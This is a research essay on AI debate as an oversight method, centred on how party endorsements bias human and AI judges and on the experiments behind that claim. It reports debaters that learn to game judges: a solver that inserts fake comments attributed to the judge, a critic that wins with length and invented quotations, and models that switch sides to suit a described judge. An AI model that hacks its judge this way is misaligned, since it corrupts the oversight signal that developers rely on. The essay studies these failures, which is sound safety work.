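Bob could answer by citing another party's position, such as "The Orchard Party opposes this bill." Suppose Harbour's support deserves a ratio of 1.5 and Orchard's opposition deserves 2/3. The two should cancel out and leave Mara at 50%. If she ignores Orchard because she doesn't trust it, she stays at 60%. If she takes Orchard's opposition as a good sign, with a ratio of 1.25, Bob's reply moves her to 65%, even though it is true and relevant. Bob would do better to cite a Harbour member who voted against the bill, but there may not be one.

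The honest debater therefore starts at a disadvantage whenever the judge's party is wrong. Suppose the bill is poor, and each of Bob's sound arguments about its content halves the odds in the bill's favour. If the judge gives Harbour's endorsement its proper ratio of 1.5, the odds start at 1.5, and Bob wins with one argument, which brings them down to 0.75. If the judge treats the ratio as 4, the odds start at 4, and Bob needs three arguments to bring them below even.

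When Harbour is right, the same bias helps the honest debater. Debate with loyal judges could therefore look accurate on average while doing little to correct their party's mistakes. In the earlier example, a judge who always followed Harbour was wrong on 30% of bills. Such a judge most needs debate on those bills, but on every one of them the honest debater has to overcome the judge's loyalty.

One warning sign that Kovařík and Carey propose would probably not reveal this problem. They suggest that if swapping the order of the debaters changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. But a judge who overrates Harbour's endorsement may do so whether Alice speaks first or last.

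### A contest over parties

An honest debater who is losing because of an endorsement may decide to argue about the party too. Suppose the bill is poor and each debater can devote its main turn either to the bill's content or to the parties. On content, Alice's argument multiplies the odds that the bill is good by 1.5, and Bob's stronger argument divides them by 2. On parties, Alice can cite Harbour's endorsement, which multiplies the odds by 3, and Bob can cite a donation to Harbour from the pipe-repair company, which divides them by 2.5. The table shows the judge's final probability that the bill is good, starting from 50%.

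| | Bob argues content | Bob argues parties |
|---|---|---|
| Alice argues content | 43% | 38% |
| Alice argues parties | 60% | 55% |

Alice and Bob each do better by arguing about parties, whatever the other does. Both therefore do so, and the judge ends up 55% confident in Alice's side, which is wrong. If both had argued about content, Bob, the honest debater, would have won. He can't fix this alone, because if he went back to content while Alice kept citing Harbour, the judge would be 60% confident in her side. Training on these verdicts would teach both debaters to argue about parties, and the judge would learn little about the bill.

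These numbers are invented, and different ones would reverse the result. In Bullock's experiments, policy content affected opinions at least as much as party positions did. If Bob's figures on what a family of six would pay divided the odds by 4, he would do better by arguing content and would win even if Alice cited Harbour. The risk is greatest when the content is complicated, the turns are short and the judge is strongly attached to a party.

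### The advantage of honest arguments

Selective citation involves no lying, so the original assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie can hold and still give no protection against it. Selective citation is a bigger problem for the broader assumption that true arguments are easier to defend than false ones, because in a debate about endorsements, the debater on the wrong side can also make true statements that are easy to defend.

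The honest debater still has an advantage when the judge is missing a fact, provided it knows the fact, can prove it and has space to report it. Competition helps much less when the judge has the facts but gives one of them too much weight. The honest debater then needs an argument about weight that the judge will accept, and the judge's party can determine which debater has the easier job. Milgrom and Roberts's result has the same limit, because at best a decision maker chooses as she would if she knew everything relevant. Ivo could hear and believe what all five bodies decided and still side with Alice because Harbour was the one that said yes.

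## What experiments with human and AI judges show

The most direct test of Alice's sentence would give many judges the same debate, include the sentence for only half of them, and then repeat the experiment with the parties reversed. The debate experiments with human judges varied other things. Liu and colleagues changed the style of one side's speeches. Carro and colleagues (2026) compared debate with consultancy among people who started with true or false beliefs about a subject, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports the same comparison among people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Other researchers did vary endorsers and party labels, but they had AI models respond to short texts instead of debates. The debate experiments show how well an opponent makes up for a judge's other weaknesses, and the short-text experiments show whether an AI judge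 would react to an endorser at all.

### When one debater changes its style

For their experiment, Liu and colleagues made 68 debates from four detective stories. Each story had one ordinary debate and sixteen altered ones, in which only one side used one of four techniques: anchoring (which exploits people's attachment to what they heard first), fallacies, technical jargon or extra length. That side accused the real culprit in half of the altered debates and an innocent suspect in the other half. Each participant judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

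Votes shifted by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using a technique (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant alone. The experiment therefore shows that manipulative style can win votes, but not which techniques do.

The experimenters kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so the 8.6-point effect comes from manipulations that had already worked on some judge. Ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. This selection is a smaller flaw when the results are applied to AI debate, because training also keeps whatever has moved a judge.

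After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the debate. Only 30% could identify the side that had used a technique. These people chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a manipulation may have helped them discount it, much as Ferrari's warning led Republicans to discount their party's support. But people who had already rejected one side may have been quicker to call it manipulative.

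Mara can't miss an endorsement, since it is a plain sentence with the party's name in it, but it is harder for her to see how far the name has swayed her. The detective debates also used the same techniques on every participant. Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour what they already believe, because it is difficult to manipulate through text alone. A party endorsement may be an exception, because it is a short text whose effect depends on what the judge already believes.

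Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order of the sides never changed within a story, so the two percentages come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier. If order does matter that much, Alice should cite Harbour in its opening statement.

Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons, such as a suspect's motive. The equivalent in the water debate would be a judge who cites what the bill charges a family of six. The difference in accuracy doesn't show that telling judges to look at such evidence would help, because the people who did so may have been better judges anyway.

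### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Party loyalty is probably more like a firm prior belief than a weakness for jargon. Carro and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct such beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half of their judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed, which made related false claims seem more plausible. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and did not know what the judge believed.

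Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate about the claim they were judging. Among those who talked to a consultant, it changed from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance, though their confidence increased.

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but it does not prove that debate beats consultancy. The debate group happened to start ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve, and it finished only about nine points ahead. With 507 people split across five conditions, a nine-point difference could also be due to chance.

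Carro and colleagues asked another group about a different claim on the same topic as the debate. They were right 58.4% of the time, close to the result for the debated claim, but the figure was not reliably above 50%. Whether a correction on one claim carries over to related claims would matter a good deal in political debates. If Bob persuades Mara that Harbour misjudged the water bill, she might read Harbour's next endorsement more carefully, or she might treat the misjudgment as a single mistake.

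Confident judges were more often right. People who had read a debate, some of whom went on to discuss it in groups, gave the correct verdict 61.3% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. Training only on confident verdicts for this reason could backfire if the judges are partisan, because a partisan like Ivo would be confident whichever position Harbour took.

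The COVID-19 experiment recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who between them judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued about 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, and judges could question it in each of three rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Debate's lead at the end |
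|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 | 4.7 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 | 10.1 |

Debate improved both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics better, so debate's lead over consultancy was much larger among mainstream judges. Its 4.7-point lead among sceptics was not statistically significant.

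When a single consultant argued for the wrong answer, about 60% of mainstream judges who had started with the right one changed their minds, compared with 39% of sceptics. Mainstream judges switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 8.6% of their debates, compared with 22.9% of their consultancies. If Harbour's endorsement were the only thing Mara heard about the bill, she would be in the same position as the judges in the consultancies.

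The "mainstream" and "sceptical" groups started with almost the same accuracy, so a judge's general outlook was a poor predictor of how they would judge a particular claim. For instance, someone who believes in masks may reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of whether debate can overcome group loyalty than one would expect from the groups' labels.

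Ivo is more like the judges who began at least 70% confident. Among those who started out wrong, a third moved to the right answer after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among those who started out right, 13% moved to the wrong answer after a debate and 27% after a consultancy. Debate preserved correct beliefs better than consultancy did, but there is no sign that it was better at correcting firm mistakes, which is what judges need when their party has backed a poor bill.

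### What debaters do to win

A judge's outlook becomes a problem for training only if debaters learn to use it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found an early sign of this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. When models were given a description of the judge, such as a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice, they tended to defend the side that suited that judge.

Without a description of the judge, the models rarely abandoned the side they had taken when asked directly. With one, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often when they had no opponent, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 switched more often in debates. None of these models had been through debate training. A few lines about the judge were enough to change what they argued for, and "usually votes Harbour" would be a similar description.

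It is less clear that switching helps the debater. The real judge was another AI model instructed to be objective, and debaters won more often when they defended what they had said they believed. A separate model that compared individual arguments preferred the ones that went against the debater's own view, and rated them clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues (2025) see the debate results as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. This is only limited reassurance about endorsements, because a debater can cite one truthfully without saying anything it disbelieves.

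To examine what training does to debaters, Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems for a weaker judge model, with and without a critic. They were looking for *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to collect reward without getting better at the task. The solver without a critic soon began inserting fake comments attributed to the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained them. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly accepted wrong answers.

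With a critic, the solver did not develop these habits. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

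The critic could also hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. They limited critiques to 150 words. They also describe a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

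Carro and colleagues (2026) credit the term "judge hacking" to *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, a 2026 paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that debate has to withstand the worst claims an adversary could reach. Experiments like Carro and colleagues' own, which assign debaters a side and average over many claims, don't test this. For endorsements, the average case and the worst case differ greatly. An average judge who slightly overrates Harbour may do little harm over a random sample of bills, but a trained debater would learn to bring up Harbour when the judge is loyal and the bill is bad.

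A word limit would not stop debaters from citing uninformative party endorsements. "The Harbour Party backs this bill" takes only six words, and it becomes more attractive as debaters have less room for arguments about water prices. Instructions may not stop them either. In one version of the prompt, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. The reward for winning overrode this instruction, and the critic became as combative as it did when prompted to attack. An instruction to cite endorsements only when they are informative could fail in the same way if judges kept rewarding uninformative ones.

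Like Alice's sentence, some of the critic's nitpicks were accurate but did not show that the solution was wrong. For example, the critic would point out that a problem did not specify whether its numbers were real or complex. Such remarks sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority, so a judge that works through the solution can apparently avoid giving them too much weight.

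When the experimenters weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the critic invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge. The reply helped because the solver could point out that a quotation was invented, whereas Bob can't rebut a true endorsement by calling it false.

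A judge can sometimes work out the answer to a mathematics question for itself, but Mara can't calculate how far to trust Harbour. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones on subjective questions, but they did not train debaters on such questions.

### AI models as judges of debates

Kenton and colleagues used a weaker AI model as the judge to imitate a future in which an older model supervises the training of a newer one. Carro and colleagues (2026) found that debate helped AI judges much less than human ones, though a developer might hope that an AI judge would be free of party loyalty on political questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from six of the eight models they tested, before and after a debate, when the models were given no instruction about what to believe.

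| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the decline of Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of the models started with high scores, probably because their training data contained the facts in dispute. Debate gave them little new information and exposed them to a skilled argument for the wrong answer. An AI judge would have no stored answer about the water bill, so these scores are weak evidence of how well it would judge that debate.

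The researchers then told the models to adopt a true or a false general belief, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one, so on average the debate moved it further towards the belief it was given. With the false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell, from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

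These models may have been following the instruction to play a part instead of weighing the arguments. That would still be a problem for a developer who wanted a model to stand in for a Harbour voter as a judge, because a real Harbour voter can be persuaded to change position, while a model playing one may stay loyal as part of the role.

The COVID-19 experiment had more encouraging results with such *personas*, descriptions of a person for the model to imitate. The researchers gave GPT-4o personas based on their human judges, including each person's age, education, political stance and beliefs about the pandemic. After debates, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time with these personas and 69.8% without a persona, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

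That figure comes from debates in which the debaters had read the judge's persona and could adapt to it. When they had not read it, accuracy was 77.3%. In this case, knowing the judge's politics and beliefs did not help debaters mislead. But the debaters had not been trained to win, and the debater with the right answer could also adapt to the judge.

The personas made GPT-4o more accurate, but they did not make it agree more often with the people it was imitating. After debates, it agreed with the corresponding person 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one, where guessing would give 50%. It isn't a problem if an artificial judge is more accurate than the person it imitates on a factual claim. But if a model disagrees with Mara a third of the time on the water bill, it could be correcting her mistakes or getting her values wrong, and there is no answer key to tell us which.

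### How models react to endorsers

*Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested endorsements directly by having four models rate two invented international policies from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). One policy would create a shared digital platform for customs paperwork, and the other a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. Each description ended by saying that the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported the policy, and only the endorser changed between versions. The models gave only a number in one condition and added a short justification in the other. The last column is the average for the two Western endorsers minus the average for China and Russia.

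| Model | Response | US | EU | China | Russia | Western lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Number only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | With reasons | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Number only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With reasons | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Number only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 | 41 |
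| Gemini 2.5 Flash | With reasons | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 | 22 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Number only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek Chat | With reasons | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 | 20 |

When the models gave only a number, three of the four rated the same policies much lower if China or Russia supported them. DeepSeek, the one Chinese model, showed no significant differences. When asked for reasons, however, DeepSeek scored policies 23 points lower if China supported them and 33 points lower if Russia did, a gap as large as Claude's. Asking Gemini for reasons roughly halved its gap.

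The models' justifications were generally favorable to the policies themselves. DeepSeek wrote that European support "adds credibility" and that Russian backing "may signal ulterior motives". Some of this could be sound inference, since a government about to share reports of cyberattacks has good reason to ask who else is behind the system. Claude's scores fit that explanation fairly well. In the number-only condition, it rated the reporting system 27 points lower with Chinese support than with American support, but the customs platform only 8 points lower. Gemini's scores are harder to defend, because it took 48.5 points off the customs platform for Russian support. Chupilkin accepts that trust between governments can affect how a policy works in practice, but objects that the models consider it without being asked and don't disclose how much weight they give it.

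This is the same problem as telling Mara from Ivo, and the experiment can't solve it. Every version had an endorser, so the experiment also can't show whether American support raised the scores or Chinese support lowered them. It didn't compare good and bad versions of a policy, so it shows that endorsers affected the ratings, but not that raters relied on them instead of the policy's content.

The samples were small, with ten answers for each combination of model, policy, endorser and response type. Repeating a question ten times measures how consistently a model answers it, and two policies are few to generalise from. Chupilkin treats the scores as results of these particular prompts and model versions, not as stable traits of the models. The endorsers were states, some of them rivals, rather than parties, and a model may associate very different things with two parties in the same legislature.

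Debate judges often have to explain their verdicts, so the most important finding for debate is how asking for reasons changes the effect of an endorsement. In the American energy-law experiment, people who expected to justify their opinions showed no detectable endorsement effect. DeepSeek, by contrast, showed an endorsement effect only when it had to give reasons. Developers therefore can't assume that making an AI judge explain itself will reduce an endorser's influence.

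An older experiment did use parties. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos and asked four models, the newest being GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, whether each was positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. Each statement appeared once without a party label and once with each of four labels. Ten people had earlier done the same task with randomly assigned labels.

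The Green Party's label made the models 46 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive, compared with 22 points for people in the same type of analysis. A more conservative analysis estimated the models' increase at 14 points, so it is uncertain how much more strongly the models reacted than people did. Labels from the two centrist parties affected the models but not the people, which is a clearer difference.

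However, the models had to say what a statement meant, not whether a policy was good. One statement was "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." That could mean almost anything, so it is reasonable to use the speaker's party to interpret it. Cohen's students seem to have done something similar when they filled the gaps in a description of a jobs programme. The experiment shows that models notice and use party labels. They would need to do this to judge a bill by its supporters, but the experiment is far from showing that they judge bills that way.

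### Models do not behave like partisans

Pate and colleagues repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning, including the energy-law experiment, with ten language models. They gave the models the original texts and questions and checked whether the conditions that raised or lowered people's support had the same effect on the models. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model ranked the conditions exactly as people did. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, and several were near zero or negative.

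Refusals also made the models harder to compare. Only three of the ten answered often enough for comparison in all four studies, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did not answer often enough in any. A model's decision to answer often depended on what the text contained, such as whether it asked for a defence of the model's party affiliation. An AI judge that declines to give a verdict whenever parties come up would leave gaps in training on the debates where endorsements matter.

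The study measured how closely models resemble people, so it doesn't show that endorsements have no effect on models. A model could follow a party's endorsement closely and still fail to match the human pattern because it ignored the instruction to defend its affiliation. A model could also match people on average for some other reason. The result does rule out the assumption that researchers could learn how partisan voters would react to a debate just by testing the debate on language models.

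In two of the studies, Pate and colleagues also asked for ratings of the arguments on each side. People's support for a policy closely followed their ratings, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. The highest correlations for any model were 0.77 and 0.66, and most were lower. A debate judge should side with the better case, so a weaker link between ratings and verdicts is a weakness, whatever causes it.

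Telling a model to be partisan has a clearer effect. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) told six open models that they were typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media users. The models then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to endorse various messages. These ratings measured the model's own support for a message, and the study included no party endorsements.

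For ordinary tweets about the war in Ukraine, the left-leaning and right-leaning personas gave almost the same average scores, 3.36 and 3.43. For tweets with slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear, the left-leaning average was 2.41 and the right-leaning average was again 3.43. For passages from news articles, the gap grew less, from 0.24 points without these techniques to 0.52 with them. The messages with these techniques were not reworded versions of the ordinary ones, so their subject matter may explain part of the increase. Still, a one-line persona was enough to split a model's reactions, most of all on the kind of language a debater might use to win over a loyal judge.

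### Replacing partisan judges with models

If an AI model replaced Ivo, it would have no history of voting for Harbour and no stake in whether the party won, but Chupilkin's results suggest that it might still give an endorser's name too much weight because of its training data or later adjustments. Ivo's bias is easy to predict from how he votes, while a model's might favour one party on taxes and the other on policing, and could change with the wording of the prompt.

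A single model also repeats its bias in every debate. Suppose half of the human judges vote Harbour and half vote Orchard, and that citing Harbour's support raises a debater's vote share by 12 percentage points among Harbour judges but lowers it by 8 among Orchard judges. The citation gains only 2 points on average, so training would do little to encourage it. A model that leans 10 points towards whatever Harbour backs would reward the citation by 10 points every time. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did not change during training, so debaters could exploit a fixed error like this throughout.

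Judges' opposing party loyalties protect less against bias from endorsements when debaters know who is judging. If debaters cite Harbour's endorsement only to Harbour voters, the average gain rises from 2 points to 6. The models in the 2025 experiment needed only a short description of the judge to adjust in this way.

A large practical advantage of model judges is that they can judge the same debate hundreds of times, with the endorsement, without it and with the parties swapped, and without memory of earlier trials. Ivo can judge a debate for the first time only once, so nobody can find out what he would have decided without Alice's sentence. A developer could use repeated trials to measure how much the endorsement affects a model's judgments before training begins. DeepSeek's scores are a reason to run these trials with the exact prompt that the judge will use in training, including any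 request for an explanation.

Accuracy on factual questions is a poor reason to prefer a model for political ones. The right answer to a factual question about masks is the same for every judge, so a model that answers more such questions correctly is a better judge of them. But the right verdict on the water bill depends on the judge's values, *v*, as well as the facts. If Mara hands her verdict to a model without telling it what she cares about, the model has to supply its own values, and its answer may be one that nobody would reach with full information. If she tells it only that she votes Harbour, it may guess her preference from her party's position, as Mara herself might have done in a hurry.

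## Ways to handle endorsements in a debate, and how to test them

A developer who uses debate to judge bills has to decide what debaters may tell the judge about parties. The table compares eight rules. The second column applies if endorsements are useful shortcuts, and the third applies if they replace the judge's own reasoning.

| Rule | If endorsements are useful shortcuts | If endorsements displace judgment |
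|---|---|---|
| Allow endorsements freely | Saves the judge time and keeps the evidence | Debaters learn to cite parties instead of explaining the bill |
| Remove them | Loses what the party knows, which matters most to judges who can't follow the forecasts | Verdicts depend on the bill again, unless the judge already knows the party's position |
| Reveal them after a first verdict | Keeps the evidence, but the judge has to study the bill first | The first verdict depends on the bill, though the second may still follow the party |
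| Require the full record of who endorsed and who refused | Stops selective citation, but takes longer to read | Corrects judges who lacked facts, but loyal judges still see their party's name |
| Require the endorser's stated reason | Shows what the endorsement rests on, but takes up space | Gives the opponent a claim about the bill to attack |
| Have a neutral party supply the record | Saves the debaters space and the judge some checking | Stops debaters from repeating the endorsement, but doesn't hide it |
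| Warn the judge | May lead the judge to throw away good evidence | Lowers the endorsement's weight for judges who heed the warning |
| Use juries of mixed party loyalty | Keeps the evidence, but needs more judges | Opposite loyalties partly cancel |

### Allowing or removing endorsements

The best evidence for allowing endorsements comes from news reports. Experiments with made-up articles often find that party positions strongly affect people's policy views. Rasmus Skytte instead tested party cues as they occur in real news, and Poliscidata's *Real News, Weak Party Cues* reports that most people barely changed their views. Real reports usually contain more policy information than made-up ones and mention parties more subtly. A debate also contains plenty of policy information, but an endorsement like "The Harbour Party backs this bill" is explicit, and Alice can repeat it.

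Letting debaters cite endorsements freely looks riskier when the parties are far apart. In survey experiments on drilling and immigration, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) found that polarisation strengthened the effect of endorsements relative to substantive information and made people more confident in the resulting opinions.

Removing endorsements would help some judges and hurt others. In the earlier example, judges were right 70% of the time by always following Harbour, 50% by guessing and 80% by using the arguments well. Suppose all judges follow Harbour whenever they hear its position. If the debate omits that position, judges who can use the arguments well gain ten percentage points, and those who can only guess lose twenty. Removing it then raises average accuracy only if more than two-thirds of the judges can use the arguments well.

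Sloane's *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?* describes an experiment that supports removing endorsements. Damon Centola, Douglas Guilbeault and Joshua Becker asked 2,400 Republicans and Democrats to forecast Arctic sea ice from a NASA graph. Nearly 40% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats first misread the graph as showing an increase. Some participants then saw the answers of anonymous peers, in networks of 20 Republicans and 20 Democrats, and could revise their own twice. By the end, 88% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats read the graph correctly. But when the researchers put the parties' elephant and donkey symbols at the bottom of the screen, the improvement disappeared.

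Removing those symbols lost no information about sea ice, but banning mention of Harbour's endorsement would lose some information about the water bill. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because Mara may already know Harbour's position from the news. Even then, a ban could help, because in the California tax experiment a reminder of the party's position was enough to cancel most of the effect of the inequality graphs.

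Debaters could also signal a party without naming it. In the survey behind *A political spectrograph*, people who were told the speaker's party placed political statements at almost the same points on the political spectrum as people who weren't. So Mara could probably tell which party an argument sounds like, though the survey doesn't show whether this would sway her as much as an endorsement would.

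### Revealing endorsements after a first verdict

Forensic examiners have a similar problem, because seeing a suspect's sample first can influence how they read an unclear trace from a crime scene. One safeguard, linear sequential unmasking, has them document the trace and state their confidence before they see the sample, and limits how much they may revise their analysis afterwards. In a debate, Mara could read the arguments, record a verdict and a probability, and only then learn where Harbour stands.

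The developer could use Mara's first verdict to reward the debaters and her second to decide the bill. Alice would then gain nothing in training by mentioning Harbour, but Mara could still use the party's knowledge. The main drawback is the time Mara would spend working through arguments that she may not be able to assess. She might also stick to her first answer when the endorsement gives her a good reason to change it.

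*Preempting polarization* examines this order of events outside debate. Participants engaged with factual information about an issue that had not yet divided the parties' supporters, and formed an opinion before learning the parties' positions. The researchers looked at whether participants then conformed to their party. This order would be harder to maintain in a debate, because both debaters would be trying to win the first verdict and might hint at the parties before the judge was supposed to hear about them.

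Researchers can also detect bias by changing whether judges hear the endorsement or the arguments first. Suppose Mara starts at 50%, the arguments halve her odds that the bill is good, and the endorsement doubles them. Under Bayes' rule, she ends at 50% in either order. If judges reach different verdicts when only the order changes, then the endorsement has changed how they read the arguments, or the arguments have changed how they read the endorsement.

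### Giving the judge more information

In the example with five bodies, Mara had to guess what Alice left out. A full record would remove the need to guess, but it would still have to distinguish refusals from silence, and somebody would have to choose which bodies to include. No debate experiment has tested whether judges combine the entries in such a record correctly.

A neutral clerk could print the record before the debate begins, so that neither debater has to spend a turn on it. The closest evidence comes from *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), which asked 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of news articles from the headline and opening lines, and showed half the participants the publisher's web address. Seeing the publisher slightly raised the correlation between the average ratings of politically balanced groups and the ratings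 of professional fact-checkers, by 0.03 to 0.06.

Neutral information about a source helped a little in one experiment, but neutral party symbols hurt in another. A likely explanation is that the publisher's name helped people judge an implausible headline, whereas the symbols only reminded them of their own party. A clerk's record should therefore include facts that help people judge an endorsement, such as how a party voted on similar bills, and leave out logos and slogans.

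Requiring debaters to give the endorser's reason could help, since Robison's lobbying experiments suggest that people care why a party took its position. But no party will announce that it backed a bill to please a donor, so Alice could quote only the party's most attractive explanation. Requiring the document behind the decision, such as a forecast of poor households' bills, would be better because Mara could weigh it herself. Researchers still need to compare a bare endorsement with one that includes the party's published reason.

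The easiest option is to warn judges about endorsements, though Ferrari's warning had a clear effect only on Republicans who heard of Republican support. Telling judges to try harder looks less promising, since effort alone didn't weaken the effect of party cues in Tappin and McKay's experiments. In the sea-ice experiment, people who spent extra minutes looking at the graph alone also stayed polarised. None of these results show whether a warning brings judges closer to the judgments they would make with full information. A warning that endorsements mislead could make Mara ignore a party that is usually right.

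### Juries and how they decide

Several judges could decide a debate together. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists open questions about this, including whether to weight judges by their confidence and whether to let them discuss their views first. Carro and colleagues tested both on their claims about science and technology. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, based on the group's decision for votes, each judge's own verdict for discussions, and only the person's verdict for mixed juries.

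| Jury | How it decides | Before the debate | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | Majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Three people | Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| Two to four people | Discussion | 52.0 | 62.2 |
| One person with two AI models | Discussion | 50.5 | 57.1 |
| Three copies of one AI model | Majority vote | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| Three copies of one AI model | Vote weighted by confidence | 52.5 | 55.3 |
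| Three copies of one AI model | Discussion | 51.1 | 50.0 |
| Seven copies of one AI model | Discussion | 50.5 | 48.1 |
| Three judges from several AI models | Discussion | 59.9 | 63.1 |
| Seven judges from several AI models | Discussion | 61.3 | 64.3 |

Both gains from human voting were statistically significant, but most of the improvement seems to have come from the debate. The researchers formed 72 juries of three by grouping people who had read the same debate in earlier experiments. Across those experiments, individuals were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate, so majority voting probably added only a few percentage points.

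The average also combines juries with very different accuracy. The majority vote was right 83% of the time when most members had started with a true general belief about the topic, but only 42% of the time when most had started with a false one, or 44% with confidence weighting. A single judge with a false belief was also right 44% of the time after a debate, so voting didn't improve accuracy for the juries that most needed correction. In politics, those would be juries made up mostly of Harbour voters when Harbour is wrong.

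Weighting votes by confidence could make results worse in political debates. It worked slightly better than a simple majority in these debates, which contained no party endorsements. But if endorsements make people more confident in opinions with less substance behind them, as Druckman and colleagues found for polarised settings, the weighting would give the most influence to the judges who had followed their party.

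Discussion did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after they talked it over. Among AI judges, the effect depended on the panel's diversity. Panels of seven judges drawn from several models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, whereas panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The judges in mixed panels also had different personas, so the benefit may have come from the personas, the models or both. Nobody tested voting with mixed panels.

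Forcing three copies of one model to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0%. Larger panels were not significantly more accurate than smaller ones under any rule.

### Errors that more judges do not cancel

More judges help when their mistakes are independent and each judge is right more often than not. Suppose Harbour voters overrate their party's endorsement so much that each is right only 40% of the time about a certain type of poor bill. If they vote independently, adding judges makes the majority less accurate: a jury of three is right 35% of the time and a jury of seven 29% of the time.

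Irving argued in 2025 that this is a weak point for debate. Consulting judges often enough can overcome random errors, but judges who are systematically wrong about something need to be asked different questions. For Mara, this could mean asking how much a family of six would pay under the bill instead of whether the legislature should pass it.

Irving also sketched a rule for errors that nobody can locate in advance. If developers believe that judges are wrong on at most 5% of questions, Bob may overrule up to 5% of the judge's answers, of its choice. Alice can win only if its case holds up without those answers. A case that depends entirely on Mara's trust in Harbour would fail, because Bob would overrule that one answer.

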